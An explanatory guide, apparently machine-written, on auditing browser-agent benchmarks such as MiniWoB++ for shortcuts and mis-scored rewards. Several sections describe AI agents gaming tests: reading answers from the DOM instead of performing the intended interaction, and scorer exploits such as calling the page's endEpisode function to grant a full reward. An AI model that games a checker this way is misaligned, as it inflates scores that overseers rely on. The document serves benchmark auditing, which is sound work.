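# Shortcuts in browser-agent benchmarks: how MiniWoB++ and similar tests can be passed without the intended interaction, and how to audit them

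## What MiniWoB++ tests and what counts as a shortcut

A browser agent is an AI system, today usually a large language model with some code around it, that follows instructions by operating a web browser. It receives the current page as text, an image or both, chooses an action such as a click or a keystroke, receives the changed page, and repeats this until it finishes or runs out of time. MiniWoB++ is a collection of over 100 tiny web pages on which researchers train and test such agents. Each page has an instruction, a timer and a script that decides whether the agent has succeeded. The script mostly checks the result, so an agent can sometimes pass a scrolling test without scrolling, and its score then overstates what it can do.

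### From World of Bits to MiniWoB++

In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues wanted to extend reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) from games to the web. They needed many varied tasks, each with a clear reward. The tasks also had to stay the same between runs, but live websites change. For real sites, they had crowdworkers write questions and demonstrate the answers, and they stored the web traffic so that agents could use an offline copy. They also built MiniWoB, a set of small hand-scripted pages that change only when someone edits them and whose scripts can compute the reward.

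Liu, Guu and colleagues introduced the "++" a year later, in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018). They kept only 40 of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks, each in a window of 160 by 210 pixels, because their agent could only click page elements and type strings copied from the instruction. They then added tasks with difficulties that the old ones lacked. One requires selecting 5 to 12 checkboxes where the original required at most six, another refers to the checkboxes by synonyms, and others shuffle a form's layout between attempts.

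The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source reinforcement-learning software, now maintains the suite. Its library follows Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for such environments. The groups in the Farama Foundation's *Environments List* add up to 128 task pages:

| Group | Pages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original MiniWoB | 77 | drag-box: drag the smaller box into the larger one |
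| Copies without animation delays | 6 | choose-date-nodelay: use a date picker |
| New in MiniWoB++ | 12 | social-media-all: act on every matching post |
| Easier versions for debugging | 12 | email-inbox-noscroll: an inbox that needs no scrolling |
| Flight search | 3 | flight.AA: search for flights on a copy of an airline's site |
| Former hidden test set | 18 | phone-book: find a contact |

Five more pages belong to none of these groups because the agent has to wait for something to happen, as in chase-circle, where it must keep the mouse inside a moving circle.

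Many researchers access the pages through BrowserGym, a Python framework that puts several web benchmarks behind one interface. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) lists 125 MiniWoB tasks, allows the agent ten steps on each, and reports 625 episodes per model. BrowserGym's developers call their package an unofficial port and tell users to install one frozen version of Farama's repository. An auditor should record that version, since any later edit to a page's script can add or remove a shortcut.

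### One episode, from reset to reward

An episode is one attempt at one task page, from the reset that loads the page to the final reward. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide walks through an episode of click-test-2, a page with two buttons, ONE and TWO.

The reset returns an observation containing the instruction ("Click button ONE."), a parsed copy with the target, ONE, already extracted, a screenshot, and a list of page elements. In the list, button ONE has reference number 4 and button TWO has 5. According to the Farama Foundation's *Observation Space* page, this list includes only visible elements. BrowserGym instead supplies the whole DOM, the browser's internal tree of page elements, including those not visible on the screen.

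The agent now chooses an action from its action space, the set of actions the experimenter allows. In the guide, a short program acts as the agent. It pauses for two seconds so a person can look at the window, searches the list for an element with the text ONE, and sends the action "click element 4". The page's checker, the code that decides whether an episode passes, accepts the click, and the episode ends with a reward of about 0.8.

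Why not 1? According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward* page, the reward is 0 while the episode runs and lies between −1 and 1 when it ends, and any positive reward shrinks with the time left on the timer. If r is the reward before this penalty, t the time used and L the time limit, then for a positive r

reward = r × (L − t) / L.

With a full reward of 1 and a ten-second limit, a correct click after two seconds earns 0.8, which matches the example. The same click after eight seconds earns 0.2. The time penalty doesn't apply to failures, so a failure scores −1 regardless of speed.

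The default reward thus mixes speed with correctness, which is a problem for language models that take seconds per step. Most published work instead uses a binary reward of 1 for a pass and −1 for anything else, with no time penalty or partial credit. If an agent passes a share p of its episodes, its average binary reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so an average of 0.4 means a success rate of 70%.

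Partial credit can also inflate success rates. The flight-search pages give a reward equal to the fraction of the requested details that the agent got right, provided it filled in the required fields. Liu and colleagues switched partial rewards off for the small pages but kept them for their airline task, where they reported average reward because partial credit made the success rate artificially high. EvalScope's *MiniWoB* guide, the manual for a current evaluation tool, counts every positive reward as a success, so a half-right answer passes on any page that gives partial credit.

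### The end state and the route

The short program in Farama's guide received a reward of 0.8 even though it cannot read instructions, because the word ONE was hard-coded. The reward does not show this, for a general reason that can be written in symbols.

Write an episode as a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ): the state of the page at the start, the first action, the state after it, and so on up to the last state. (A saved trajectory usually also holds what the agent observed and whatever reasoning it wrote down.) The checker is a function C of the last state. It gives C(sₙ) = 1 if the page has reached the goal state, the end condition that the checker accepts, and 0 if not. The skill is a different sort of thing. Scrolling happens along the way, so it takes a function K of the whole trajectory to record it, with K(τ) = 1 if the agent performed the intended interaction, meaning the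 steps or skill that the task's designer wanted to test. A shortcut is then an ordinary route to the goal state for which

C(sₙ) = 1 and K(τ) = 0.

"State" has to include whatever the page's script has stored during the episode. A designer can have the script record that the agent scrolled, in which case C depends on the scrolling. If the script keeps no such record, a run with scrolling and a run without it end in the same state and earn the same reward.

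In BrowserGym's tutorial, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show how to write a new task in a few lines, and their example allows a shortcut. The setup code opens Google and asks which year Einstein was born. After every action, BrowserGym runs a second function that looks for "1879" in the agent's reply. A language model that already knows the date can pass by answering at once, without using the search engine, so passing is not evidence that the agent can search the web.

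A task's code shows what counts as success, but not which interaction the task is meant to test. Farama's list describes each page in one line, which often leaves this open. For use-slider, the description is to select a value with a slider. Pressing the arrow keys is a shortcut if the page is meant to test dragging, but not if it is meant to test whether an agent can set a slider. An auditor has to write down the intended interaction before looking at any runs, or what the agent did will influence the verdict.

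Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split the same problem into two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target skill. Outcome validity requires that a positive result from the checker means the agent succeeded at the task. An impossible task breaks the "if" in task validity, while a shortcut breaks the "only if" because the agent can succeed without having the skill, or at least without needing it. In the scores, these faults appear as false passes, which are episodes wrongly counted as successes, and false fails, which are episodes wrongly counted as failures.

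*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three facts that an audit must establish separately: the benchmark left a shortcut open, the agent used it, and the resulting score overstated the agent's ability. A shortcut that the agent never used does not affect its score. The paper also points out that an agent can make the measurement invalid without breaking any rules, so an auditor does not need to show any intent.

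### Four ways to pass that the designer did not plan

Suppose a scout leader wants to test map reading. She gives each scout a map and a compass and sends them to a hut across the hills. She waits in the hut and ticks off the names of those who arrive, so her list serves as the checker.

A valid alternative is a route that the task's designer did not foresee but that still uses the skill under test and does what was asked. It should pass, and a checker that rejects it produces a false fail. An agent that moves through a web form with the Tab key instead of the mouse is usually taking a valid alternative.

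An agent takes a shortcut when it completes a task without using the skill the task is meant to test. A scout on a map-reading test does the same if he follows signposts to the hut. He gets there and could do so again, but his arrival doesn't show that he can read a map. In MiniWoB++'s scroll-text task, the agent is meant to scroll through a text and enter its last word, but an agent whose observation already includes the full text can type the word without scrolling.

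A scorer exploit obtains a pass by altering the record instead of completing the task, like a scout who skips a walk and has a friend write her name on the list. Browser agents that are allowed to run their own code can sometimes do the equivalent by changing the variable that holds the reward or by reading the answer key.

A lucky guess resembles a shortcut because the agent reaches the goal state without the skill being tested, but a guess will not keep working. On click-test-2, an agent that presses one of the two buttons at random is right about half the time. One recording may not be enough to distinguish a guess from a shortcut, so the auditor runs the page again with fresh content to see whether the agent keeps passing. Auditors also run trivial agents, which are deliberately incapable programs such as a random clicker, to find pages that can be passed by guessing.

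Farama marks 25 of its 128 environments as nondeterministic, meaning that the same random seed (the number that fixes a page's random content) may not reproduce the same episode. Animations, fonts and state left over from the previous episode can all cause differences.

Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is usually called reward hacking, a term that can cover both shortcuts and scorer exploits. It is too coarse for an audit because the two need different fixes. Fixing a shortcut means changing the task or what the agent may see, while fixing a scorer exploit means keeping the score where the agent can't alter it.

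### Why researchers still use it

These pages are very simple by 2026 standards, but researchers still use them because they load instantly, vary their content at random and need no servers. Hugging Face's *BrowserGym Environment* guide recommends training agents on MiniWoB++ and then evaluating them on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic sites that takes seven backend services to run. The guide also credits MiniWoB++ with "dense rewards", which is hard to reconcile with Farama's account of a reward that stays at 0 until the end. *LifeMem* (2026), a study of agents that reuse past experience, also pairs MiniWoB++ with a harder benchmark, so that agents can go from easy pages to difficult ones.

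A shortcut can do lasting harm during training. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes training a small web agent on MiniWoB with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Over 18 runs, training produced no credible gain on tasks the agent had already mastered. The same recipe gained 22 points where the agent could find the reward by trial and error. This is how reinforcement learning should work, but it strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward. If skipping the scroll earns the same reward as scrolling and takes fewer steps, we should expect the agent to learn to skip it.

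Researchers also use the suite to test for specific abilities. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) treats MiniWoB as a measure of "atomic web skills" that its agents had not practised on these pages. Training on examples from a stronger model raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 63.2% to 69.0%, a gain equivalent to about seven of the 125 task types. Nothing suggests that shortcuts produced this gain, but it is small enough that attributing it to better clicking and typing requires knowing how many of the 125 tasks an agent can pass without either.

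The same results show that the suite barely separates stronger models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.7% and the much lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 74.1%, but they differed by nine points on WebArena. Many pages leave no room for improvement. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (October 2026), a study of agents that learn from their mistakes, excluded the many task types that its base model already solved and kept four on which the model still struggled. The model passed 42 of 100 episodes of these four on the first try. The hardest was social-media-all, with 6 passes out of 25. Liu and colleagues introduced that page in 2018, and their best system never solved it.

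## How a scripted page can be passed without the intended steps

An audit of MiniWoB++ starts with the code that determines whether a task is passed. For each task page, the auditor writes down the instruction, the intended interaction and the exact values the checker reads, then looks for a way to produce those values without that interaction. The auditor needs only the page's file and a browser for this step, not an agent.

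### Reading a checker

Each task page is an HTML file. The Farama Foundation's *Viewing the Environments* guide shows where the files are (miniwob/html/miniwob/) and how to open them in a browser. Doing a task by hand before reading its code makes it easier to write down the intended steps.

A sample page in the Farama Foundation's *Creating a Custom Environment* tutorial makes a good first exercise. The instruction is to click a button labelled Hello a certain number of times and then click Submit. At the start of each episode, the script picks the required number at random, from 2 to 5, and it then counts the clicks on Hello. When the agent clicks Submit, the script compares the two numbers. If they match, it calls `core.endEpisode(1.0, true)`, which ends the episode with a reward of 1. If they differ, it calls `core.endEpisode(-1.0, false)`. The second argument switches the time penalty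 on or off.

An auditor can read almost any of these pages by finding the calls to `endEpisode` and working backwards. Here the passing call depends on a number that the script fixes at the start and another that changes only when Hello is clicked. The page has no box for typing in a count, so an agent limited to the mouse and keyboard can pass only by clicking Hello.

An agent can still pass a quarter of the episodes by ignoring the instruction and always clicking three times, because only four numbers are possible. If the action space lets an agent run its own code in the page, it could also call `core.endEpisode(1.0, true)` without clicking anything, which would be a scorer exploit.

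The observation can also spare the agent from reading the instruction, because it includes a parsed copy, as the click-test-2 example showed. In the tutorial, the designer supplies a small function that extracts the number of clicks, and the demonstration program uses that number without reading the sentence. This is harmless on a page about clicking. Receiving an already parsed request would matter on email-inbox-nl-turk, where each kind of request is worded in 100 different ways. According to the tutorial, a designer can make the function return an empty list.

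The example in BrowserGym's *Creating a custom task* has a much wider gap between the instruction and the check, like the Einstein question. The instruction is to search for the Eiffel Tower's Wikipedia page, but the validation function checks only the browser's current address, so an agent that is allowed to enter addresses can pass by going straight to the article.

For any page, then, the auditor looks for ways to learn the answer without the intended interaction and ways to enter the result without it.

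### Ten task pages

The Farama Foundation's documentation describes each page and often gives sample instructions, but the check is in the HTML file. The entries below for what the checker reads are therefore inferences from the descriptions, and an auditor should confirm them in the code. An older version of the foundation's task list helps identify the intended interaction, because it groups tasks by the actions they need, such as dragging, hovering or typing text that is not in the instruction.

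| Task page | Intended interaction | Checker probably reads | Possible way around | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scroll-text | Scroll to the end of a text and enter its last word | The word entered | Read the word from the DOM | Shortcut likely |
| scroll-text-2 | Scroll a text to its top or bottom | The scroll position | Submit at once, if the text starts in the right place | Holds if it starts elsewhere |
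| click-collapsible-2 | Open sections to find a link, then click it | Which link the agent clicked | Find the right section in the hidden part of the DOM | Can skip the search, but not the click |
| choose-date | Find a date in a pop-up calendar | The date in the field | Type the date | Shortcut unless the field refuses typing |
| use-slider | Drag a slider to a value | The slider's value | Press the arrow keys | Holds for setting a slider, but not for dragging |
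| copy-paste | Copy a text and paste it | The text in the target field | Retype it | Shortcut only if the clipboard is the point |
| count-shape | Look at a picture and count shapes | The number chosen | Count elements in the DOM | Shortcut if the page is a vision test |
| count-sides | Look at a shape and count its sides | The number chosen | Guess | Probably holds |
| use-autocomplete | Type a few letters and pick a suggestion | The final text | Type the whole entry | Shortcut likely |
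| click-test | Click the only button | The click | None needed | Holds, but is hard to fail |

Copy-paste shows why the intended interaction needs its own column. Its name suggests that the page tests the clipboard, but the older list puts it under free typing, next to arithmetic and reading from tables, so whoever grouped the tasks expected agents to type the text out. A check on the target field can't distinguish pasted text from retyped text.

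The older list classifies use-slider as a dragging task, so using the arrow keys would be a shortcut. An agent normally can't type the value, because a slider has no text box.

The use-autocomplete task description requires the agent to use the element "efficiently". If the checker compares only the final text, efficiency is measured only indirectly, through the time penalty, since typing a whole entry may take longer than picking a suggestion. Most published work drops the time penalty, and in that case nothing enforces the efficiency requirement.

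Click-test's checker is accurate, but a pass shows only that the agent can click. The page has one button, so there is no wrong one to choose, and an agent that clicks at random will eventually hit it.

### Scroll-text: the word below the edge of the box

In the *scroll-text* task, the text is presumably too long for its box, so a person has to scroll to see the last word. The Farama Foundation's page for the task lists no parsed fields, so the instruction doesn't reveal the word. If an agent can get the word without scrolling, it does so from the list of page elements.

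According to the Farama Foundation's *Javascript API* page, the library gives each line of text its own entry in that list when an element contains text and other things, but puts all the text in the element's own entry when it contains only text. A text area contains only text, so its entry should include all of it, even the lines that are out of sight.

The documentation mentions values only for input fields, so this shortcut may fail if the script fills the text area by setting its value instead of writing its content. To check, the auditor can reset the page, print the first observation and search it for the last word. If the word is there, the agent doesn't have to scroll.

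An agent that receives only screenshots can't do this, so it has to scroll to pass. Two agents could therefore both score 100% on scroll-text when only one of them has shown that it can scroll.

This shortcut doesn't work on the companion page, the Farama Foundation's *scroll-text-2*, where the instruction is to scroll the text to the bottom or top and submit. Success depends on the scroll position, so knowing the text doesn't help. Pressing a key that jumps to the end would be valid, since it still moves the view as the instruction requires.

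The auditor should check where the text is when the episode starts. If it always starts at the top, every instruction to scroll to the top is already satisfied, and an agent can pass by pressing Submit immediately. If half the instructions were to scroll to the top, an agent that never scrolls would pass half the episodes.

### Click-collapsible-2: the link in a closed section

This page has several collapsible sections containing links. The agent must click a specified link, which it is meant to find by opening a section, looking through it, and moving on to the next one if the link isn't there. The checker most likely responds to a click on the right link and doesn't record which sections the agent opened.

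For a complete shortcut, the agent would have to know about the link while its section was closed and be able to click it there. According to the Farama Foundation, its interface's click function works on an element "regardless of its location and visibility", so clicking a hidden link is possible. But the agent has to supply the link's reference number, and the interface assigns these numbers only to visible elements, so a link that has never been visible has none.

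In BrowserGym, an agent that receives the whole DOM can read which section contains the link without opening any of them. It still has to open that section before clicking the link, because an ordinary mouse click has to land on something the browser is displaying. But it skips the search, which is most of what makes this page harder than clicking a visible link. EvalScope uses BrowserGym but shows the model an accessibility tree, the simplified version of a page that browsers prepare for screen readers. These trees normally leave out hidden content, so the model should have to search.

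The same click function may make scrolling unnecessary on other pages. Farama lists an easier version of email-inbox called email-inbox-noscroll, so the designers evidently considered scrolling part of the original's difficulty. Yet the library can click an email wherever it is, as long as the agent has its reference number. The element list probably includes emails outside the window, since the Farama Foundation notes that an element's coordinates relative to the screen can be negative, which means it is above or to the left of the visible area. If so, an agent can open an email at the bottom of the inbox without scrolling down to it.

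### Choose-date: typing past the calendar

The description on the Farama Foundation's *choose-date* page is "Learn to operate a date picker tool", and a typical instruction is "Select 01/14/2016 as the date and hit submit." A date picker is a small calendar that opens when the user clicks a field. The user uses the arrows to reach the correct month and clicks a day, and the date appears in the field.

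The checker probably compares the field's content with the requested date. If the field also accepts typing, an agent can enter 01/14/2016 as text and submit. EvalScope allows a `fill` action that writes a value straight into a field. If the designer marked the field `readonly`, typing has no effect and the agent has to use the calendar. An auditor should check the HTML for `readonly` first and then try typing, because a script can also block typing.

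Typing the date would let an agent skip getting to the right month. This is evidently the hard part of the task, because the easier versions limit which months are used. Choose-date-easy uses only dates in December, and choose-date-medium uses dates in November and December. These limits also suggest that the calendar opens on December.

If the calendar opens on December, an agent using it to select January 14 has to click the field, the back arrow eleven times, the day and Submit. That takes 14 actions, but EvalScope's default budget is ten steps with one action each, so the earliest month the agent can select from is May. Dates from January to April make up 121 of the 366 days in 2016, so about a third of the episodes would be impossible to complete this way if the script picks dates evenly. If the field accepts typed dates, an agent that types needs only two or three actions, so this budget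 would reward agents for avoiding the calendar that the page is meant to test.

Double-clicking the arrow, which EvalScope also permits, might move the calendar back two months at a time and bring January within the step limit. That would be a valid alternative. The auditor should still try the longest intended route on every page and count the steps, because a tight step limit can make a shortcut the only practical way to pass.

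In *enter-date*, by contrast, typing the date is plausibly what the designer wanted. The Farama Foundation's page for the task describes it as using the date input, and the instructions are almost the same as those for *choose-date*, with "Enter" instead of "Select". The parsed instructions fit this reading. *Enter-date* gives the date as one value, ready for typing, while *choose-date* splits it into the day, month and year that an agent needs to navigate a calendar.

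### Count-shape: the picture in the markup

On count-shape, the agent has to count shapes and, judging by the older list, click the answer. On visual-addition, it has to count blocks and type the total. The name "visual-addition" suggests fairly clearly that the agent is meant to count the blocks by looking at them.

A web page can draw a picture by describing each shape as a separate element. The DOM then lists the shapes, so a program could count the circles by counting the elements with the tag "circle", without using an image. A page can also have a script paint pixels on a blank surface called a canvas, in which case the DOM has a single entry for the canvas and no record of what is painted on it.

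Count-shape and visual-addition probably use separate elements. The observation in Farama's library includes each element's tag, classes, and foreground and background colors, which may be enough to answer without the image. A question about color could need the image if the page stores a shape's color outside those two color fields. The auditor can check this by printing the first observation.

Count-sides is probably different, because the older list groups it with tasks on a "canvas-like element", such as finding the center of a circle and bisecting an angle. If the shape is drawn on a canvas, the markup doesn't show how many sides it has, and an agent without vision can only guess. An agent that does well on count-shape and visual-addition but poorly on count-sides may be counting tags.

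Counting tags is a shortcut only if the score is supposed to measure vision. It is a good way to count, and in some real jobs it would be better than counting by sight.

### How a reward becomes a success

A checker outputs a number, and someone has to decide which numbers count as passes. Farama's library has four functions for this, called reward processors. The original processor returns the default reward with its time penalty, and the binary processor returns 1 or −1. The raw processor removes the time penalty but keeps partial credit. The thresholded processor returns 1 if the partial reward reaches a cutoff that the experimenter chooses.

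Suppose that an agent fills in a form with four details and gets three right, for a raw reward of 0.75, after using 40% of the time limit. The results are:

| Rule | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | Not decided |
| Raw | 0.75 | Not decided |
| Binary | −1 | No |
| Thresholded at 0.7 | 1 | Yes |
| Thresholded at 0.8 | −1 | No |
| Any positive reward | Positive | Yes |

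The last rule is EvalScope's, which applies it to the reward it receives from BrowserGym.

The any-positive rule removes the effect of the time penalty, which shrinks a positive reward but never makes it negative. A slow correct answer therefore still passes if it comes before the time limit. A partially correct answer that earns 0.75 also passes, because any positive reward counts.

An evaluator who saved only the original rewards can't work out the binary success rate later, because a reward of 0.75 could mean a complete answer after a quarter of the time or a three-quarters-correct answer given instantly. Applying a cutoff to the original reward doesn't solve this. A cutoff of 0.5, for example, would wrongly fail every correct answer that takes more than half the time limit.

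EvalScope's result for a reward of 0.75 depends on how BrowserGym handles that reward first. A BrowserGym task returns a decimal reward and a flag for whether the episode is over. BrowserGym's usage example for MiniWoB++ prints both but gives no rule for success. EvalScope records a success if BrowserGym passes 0.75 along unchanged or turns every positive reward into 1, and a failure if BrowserGym gives 1 only for full credit and 0 otherwise. An auditor can check this by reading the validation function in BrowserGym's MiniWoB package, or by submitting a partly correct form and looking at the result.

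The rule can matter a lot on the flight-search pages. The Farama Foundation's *flight.AA* page lists seven fields, including the two cities, the travel dates, and a choice between one-way and round trip. An agent gets partial credit only if it fills in every required field and stays on the page; otherwise the reward is −1.

Take an agent that always fills in the required fields and gets each of the seven right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Under the binary rule it needs all seven, and its success rate is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. With a threshold of 0.75 it needs six of the seven:

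0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1 ≈ 0.85.

Under the any-positive rule, the agent needs only one correct field, so it almost always passes. The same agent's success rate is 48%, 85% or almost 100%, depending on the rule.

A very poor agent can also pass under the last rule. It could fill the required fields with the wrong cities and dates, leave the choice between one-way and round trip at its default, and earn 1/7 if that default happened to be right. Equal weights are also a problem because some mistakes are worse than others. On the Farama Foundation's *flight.Alaska-auto* page, a search with the wrong seat type and a search for the wrong destination both earn 6/7, but the second is useless to the traveler.

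The flight pages may not affect EvalScope's headline score. Farama's groups contain 128 pages, including three flight pages, and BrowserGym lists 125 tasks. The difference of three suggests that BrowserGym leaves out the flight pages, but the count alone doesn't prove it, so an auditor should check the list of task names.

According to the Farama Foundation, some tasks give partial credit based on how close the answer is to the correct one, and these need the thresholded processor. Likely examples are circle-center and bisect-angle, where an agent clicks on a point and may be off by a few pixels. A binary rule could fail an answer that any person would accept, while a rule that passes any positive reward could accept a click nowhere near the center if the page gives some credit for it. Neither rule suits every page, so the auditor should note for each one whether it gives partial credit and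 what a user would accept as done.

### Known faults and fixes in the task pages

Some pages have faults that affect scores without offering any shortcut. The six "nodelay" pages exist because the originals have animations, or change state when the browser window loses focus. A click that arrives while a section is still sliding open can miss its target, causing a false fail. Farama kept the original pages alongside the new ones, so scores on choose-date and choose-date-nodelay come from different tests.

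The release notes for Farama Foundation's *MiniWoB++ v1.0* list several repairs. The developers corrected the scaling of screenshots, which could have misled an agent that chooses where to click from the image. They made pages reproducible from a random seed where they could. They also renamed drag-item to drag-circle and drag-shape to drag-single-shape because the old names were easy to confuse with those of other tasks. Comparing old and new results by task name therefore requires matching the old names to the new ones.

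Version 1.0 also added dragging, scrolling and key combinations to the actions in the Python library. Before that, an agent limited to the library's own actions had no scroll command and couldn't press a copy shortcut. Old passes on scroll-text or copy-paste with that interface are therefore worth rechecking, since the agent may have had to complete the task another way.

The checks seem to have changed little. According to the notes for the earlier legacy release, the HTML, CSS and JavaScript files "have remained mostly the same since the initial release". A shortcut that existed in 2018 probably still exists unless someone fixed that page.

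Reproducibility is still incomplete. Some state carries over between episodes, which the Farama Foundation attributes to jQuery UI, the library behind some of the pages' ready-made controls. If a slider stayed where the last agent left it, for example, the next episode could begin further from its target than the designer planned, or already on it. Some scripts also use a varying number of random values while building a page, so the same seed can produce different content. Farama recommends waiting at least 150 milliseconds to let the browser finish certain tasks. EvalScope opens a fresh browser context for every episode, which should prevent leftover state but not the other problems.

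Fixes also reach users unevenly. The Farama Foundation published version 1.1.0 of its package in August 2026, while BrowserGym points its users to the frozen version mentioned earlier. EvalScope downloads and stores its own copy on first use. An auditor who reads the newest files may therefore see a different checker from the one that produced a published score. A standard file-comparison tool shows which pages differ between the two versions, and the auditor's notes on those pages have to be based on the version the agent ran on.

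## Deciding what the agent may see and do

An agent's interface limits how it can reach the end states that a page's checker accepts. The experimenter sets the observation and action spaces separately, so an agent may be able to read the DOM but have to use a mouse, or see only screenshots but be allowed to run code. Changing either space can change the skill a page tests, even if the page stays the same.

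### Five interfaces to the same page

In an example from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, an agent has to upvote the first post on a page. It can click the screen 121 pixels across and 197 down, send `click("169")` using the number BrowserGym assigned to the button, or run a line of code that finds the form containing the text "17705" and clicks the button inside. A checker that tests only for the vote gives all three the same result. Even the click by coordinates doesn't prove that the agent found the button by sight, because BrowserGym's observation includes the coordinates of every element.

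The Farama Foundation's *Action Space* page lists 14 types of action, from which the experimenter picks a subset. BrowserGym's *Action space* page has a longer list, which includes opening any address and running any Python code. The main options differ in which intended steps they remove:

| Interface | Steps that disappear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | None that a person would need | On count-shape, the agent has to look at the shapes |
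| Page elements, with clicks by element number | Reading the image, aiming, and often scrolling | On email-inbox, the agent may be able to open an email that is out of view |
| Supplied strings | Finding the text to type and spelling it out | On book-flight, the agent picks the city from a short list |
| Direct URLs | Following links, using menus and searching | The agent opens the Eiffel Tower article without looking for it |
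| Code in the page | Potentially all of them | A script fills in the form, or ends the episode with a full reward |

Element-level actions can replace more than clicks. In BrowserGym, an agent can drag one element onto another or pick an option from a drop-down menu by element number, without holding down a mouse button or aiming at anything.

One of Farama's actions clicks a chosen element and types in a chosen string parsed from the instruction, so an agent can fill in a text box by picking two numbers, one for the element and one for the string. Letting an agent open URLs directly matters less on MiniWoB++'s single pages than on large sites where most of the work is finding the right page.

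The description "mouse and keyboard" is also incomplete, because an agent whose screen includes the browser's address bar can click there and type a URL.

### CC-Net: a mouse and keyboard, plus the DOM

Many early MiniWoB++ agents acted directly on page elements. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues returned to the mouse and keyboard. They collected 2.4 million demonstrations, about 6,300 hours of work, from 77 people and trained an agent called CC-Net to imitate them while also learning from reward. CC-Net received a small screenshot, the instruction and a list of DOM elements. It could use the mouse and its wheel, press keys, or enter a whole string from a dictionary supplied with the task. It matched the average human score across 104 task pages.

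The researchers then retrained the agent separately on each modified version of the interface. Its performance fell by 75% without the DOM but much less without the screenshot, even on pages with drawn shapes and lines. They found that the DOM described those drawings too. An agent can therefore probably solve even count-sides from the markup, so CC-Net's perfect score on that page is weak evidence that it could see the shape.

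The 75% drop shows that CC-Net depended on the DOM, but not that it skipped any intended steps. For example, it scored 0.96 on scroll-text, where it could have scrolled to the last word or read it in the element list. Counting its wheel movements and scroll-bar drags would help show which it did.

The case is clearer on text-transform, where the agent has to type the distorted letters shown in a captcha image. The DOM contains the same text in plain form, so the task tests copying instead of image reading for an agent that reads the DOM. CC-Net still scored only 0.60, against 0.86 for people.

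*From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller loss, about 10%, from removing the supplied strings. CC-Net had learned from the human demonstrations to highlight text in the instruction and drag it into the box. This is also a shortcut on a page meant to test typing, and it affects the human baseline too, because the demonstrators often did it themselves.

In another version, the agent clicked and typed by element number and could no longer solve pages that required dragging, highlighting or clicking a particular point on a canvas. The comparison was somewhat unfair to this version, because the human recordings contained no such actions to imitate. But it shows that an element-level interface can make some pages easier and others impossible, and an average score over all pages hides both effects.

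### Pix2Act: screenshots only

Shaw and colleagues showed that many of the pages can be solved by sight, so CC-Net's collapse without the DOM does not mean that they were all too hard to solve that way. Their agent, Pix2Act, received only a screenshot, with the instruction and mouse pointer drawn on it, and used generic mouse and keyboard actions.

Pix2Act's underlying model had already learned to predict a simplified version of a page's HTML from a screenshot. After imitating human demonstrations, Pix2Act scored 66.5 out of 100, compared with 17.1 without that earlier training. The researchers then used tree search, which tries different sequences of actions and looks ahead to their results, to find successful episodes for further training. The score rose to 93.1 after one round and 96.2 after two, higher than human crowdworkers scored.

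This result covers 59 of the 104 pages. Shaw and colleagues chose pages whose human recordings they could convert to their own format, regardless of how well the agent did on them. They left out pages that involve scrolling, including email-inbox and book-flight, because the recorded scrolling was hard to convert. The score of 96.2 is therefore good evidence that the agent could read and click by sight, but it doesn't show whether the agent could scroll.

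Pix2Act's nearly four-to-one advantage over CC-Net without the DOM is also an estimate. Humphreys and colleagues did not report scores for individual pages in that test, so Shaw and colleagues assumed that the 75% drop applied equally to their 59 pages.

Restricting an agent to screenshots doesn't stop it from taking shortcuts that a person could take on the same screen. The tree search used in training penalized extra steps, so if the choose-date task accepts typed dates, training would have favored typing the date over using the calendar.

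### The same games with and without code

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two interfaces on the same set of games. It has 114 levels of six puzzle games, grouped into 16 objectives with an hour for each. In Rush Hour, for example, the player slides vehicles aside to let one out. In Maze Paint, the player slides through a maze until every cell is painted. A human solved all 16 objectives.

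In the first setting, the agent sees screenshots and can act only through the graphical user interface (GUI), by clicking, dragging and pressing keys. In the second, it can also write and run programs that process the screenshots. In both settings, the rules forbid reading the DOM, the game's source code or its hidden state, and the agent must make every move with the mouse and keyboard.

The table gives the percentage of objectives solved, averaged so that each game counts equally. The last column gives the percentage of steps in the setting with code in which the agent only looked at the screen or used the mouse and keyboard.

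| Agent | GUI only | With code | Screen-only steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 91.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 82.8 | 80.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 71.1 | 88.3 | 8.5 |
| Kimi-k3 | 56.7 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 53.9 | 76.1 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 53.9 | 67.2 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 48.3 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 45.0 | 39.4 | 52.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 33.9 | 36.1 | 65.4 |
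| GLM-5.3-Flash | 33.9 | 39.4 | 51.0 |

Code raised the scores of six agents, lowered three and left the best one unchanged. It also changed the ranking. GPT-6-Sol is 11.7 points ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol without code and 8.3 points behind with it. Each agent had only one attempt at each objective in each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Sol's 17-point gain comes from just three objectives.

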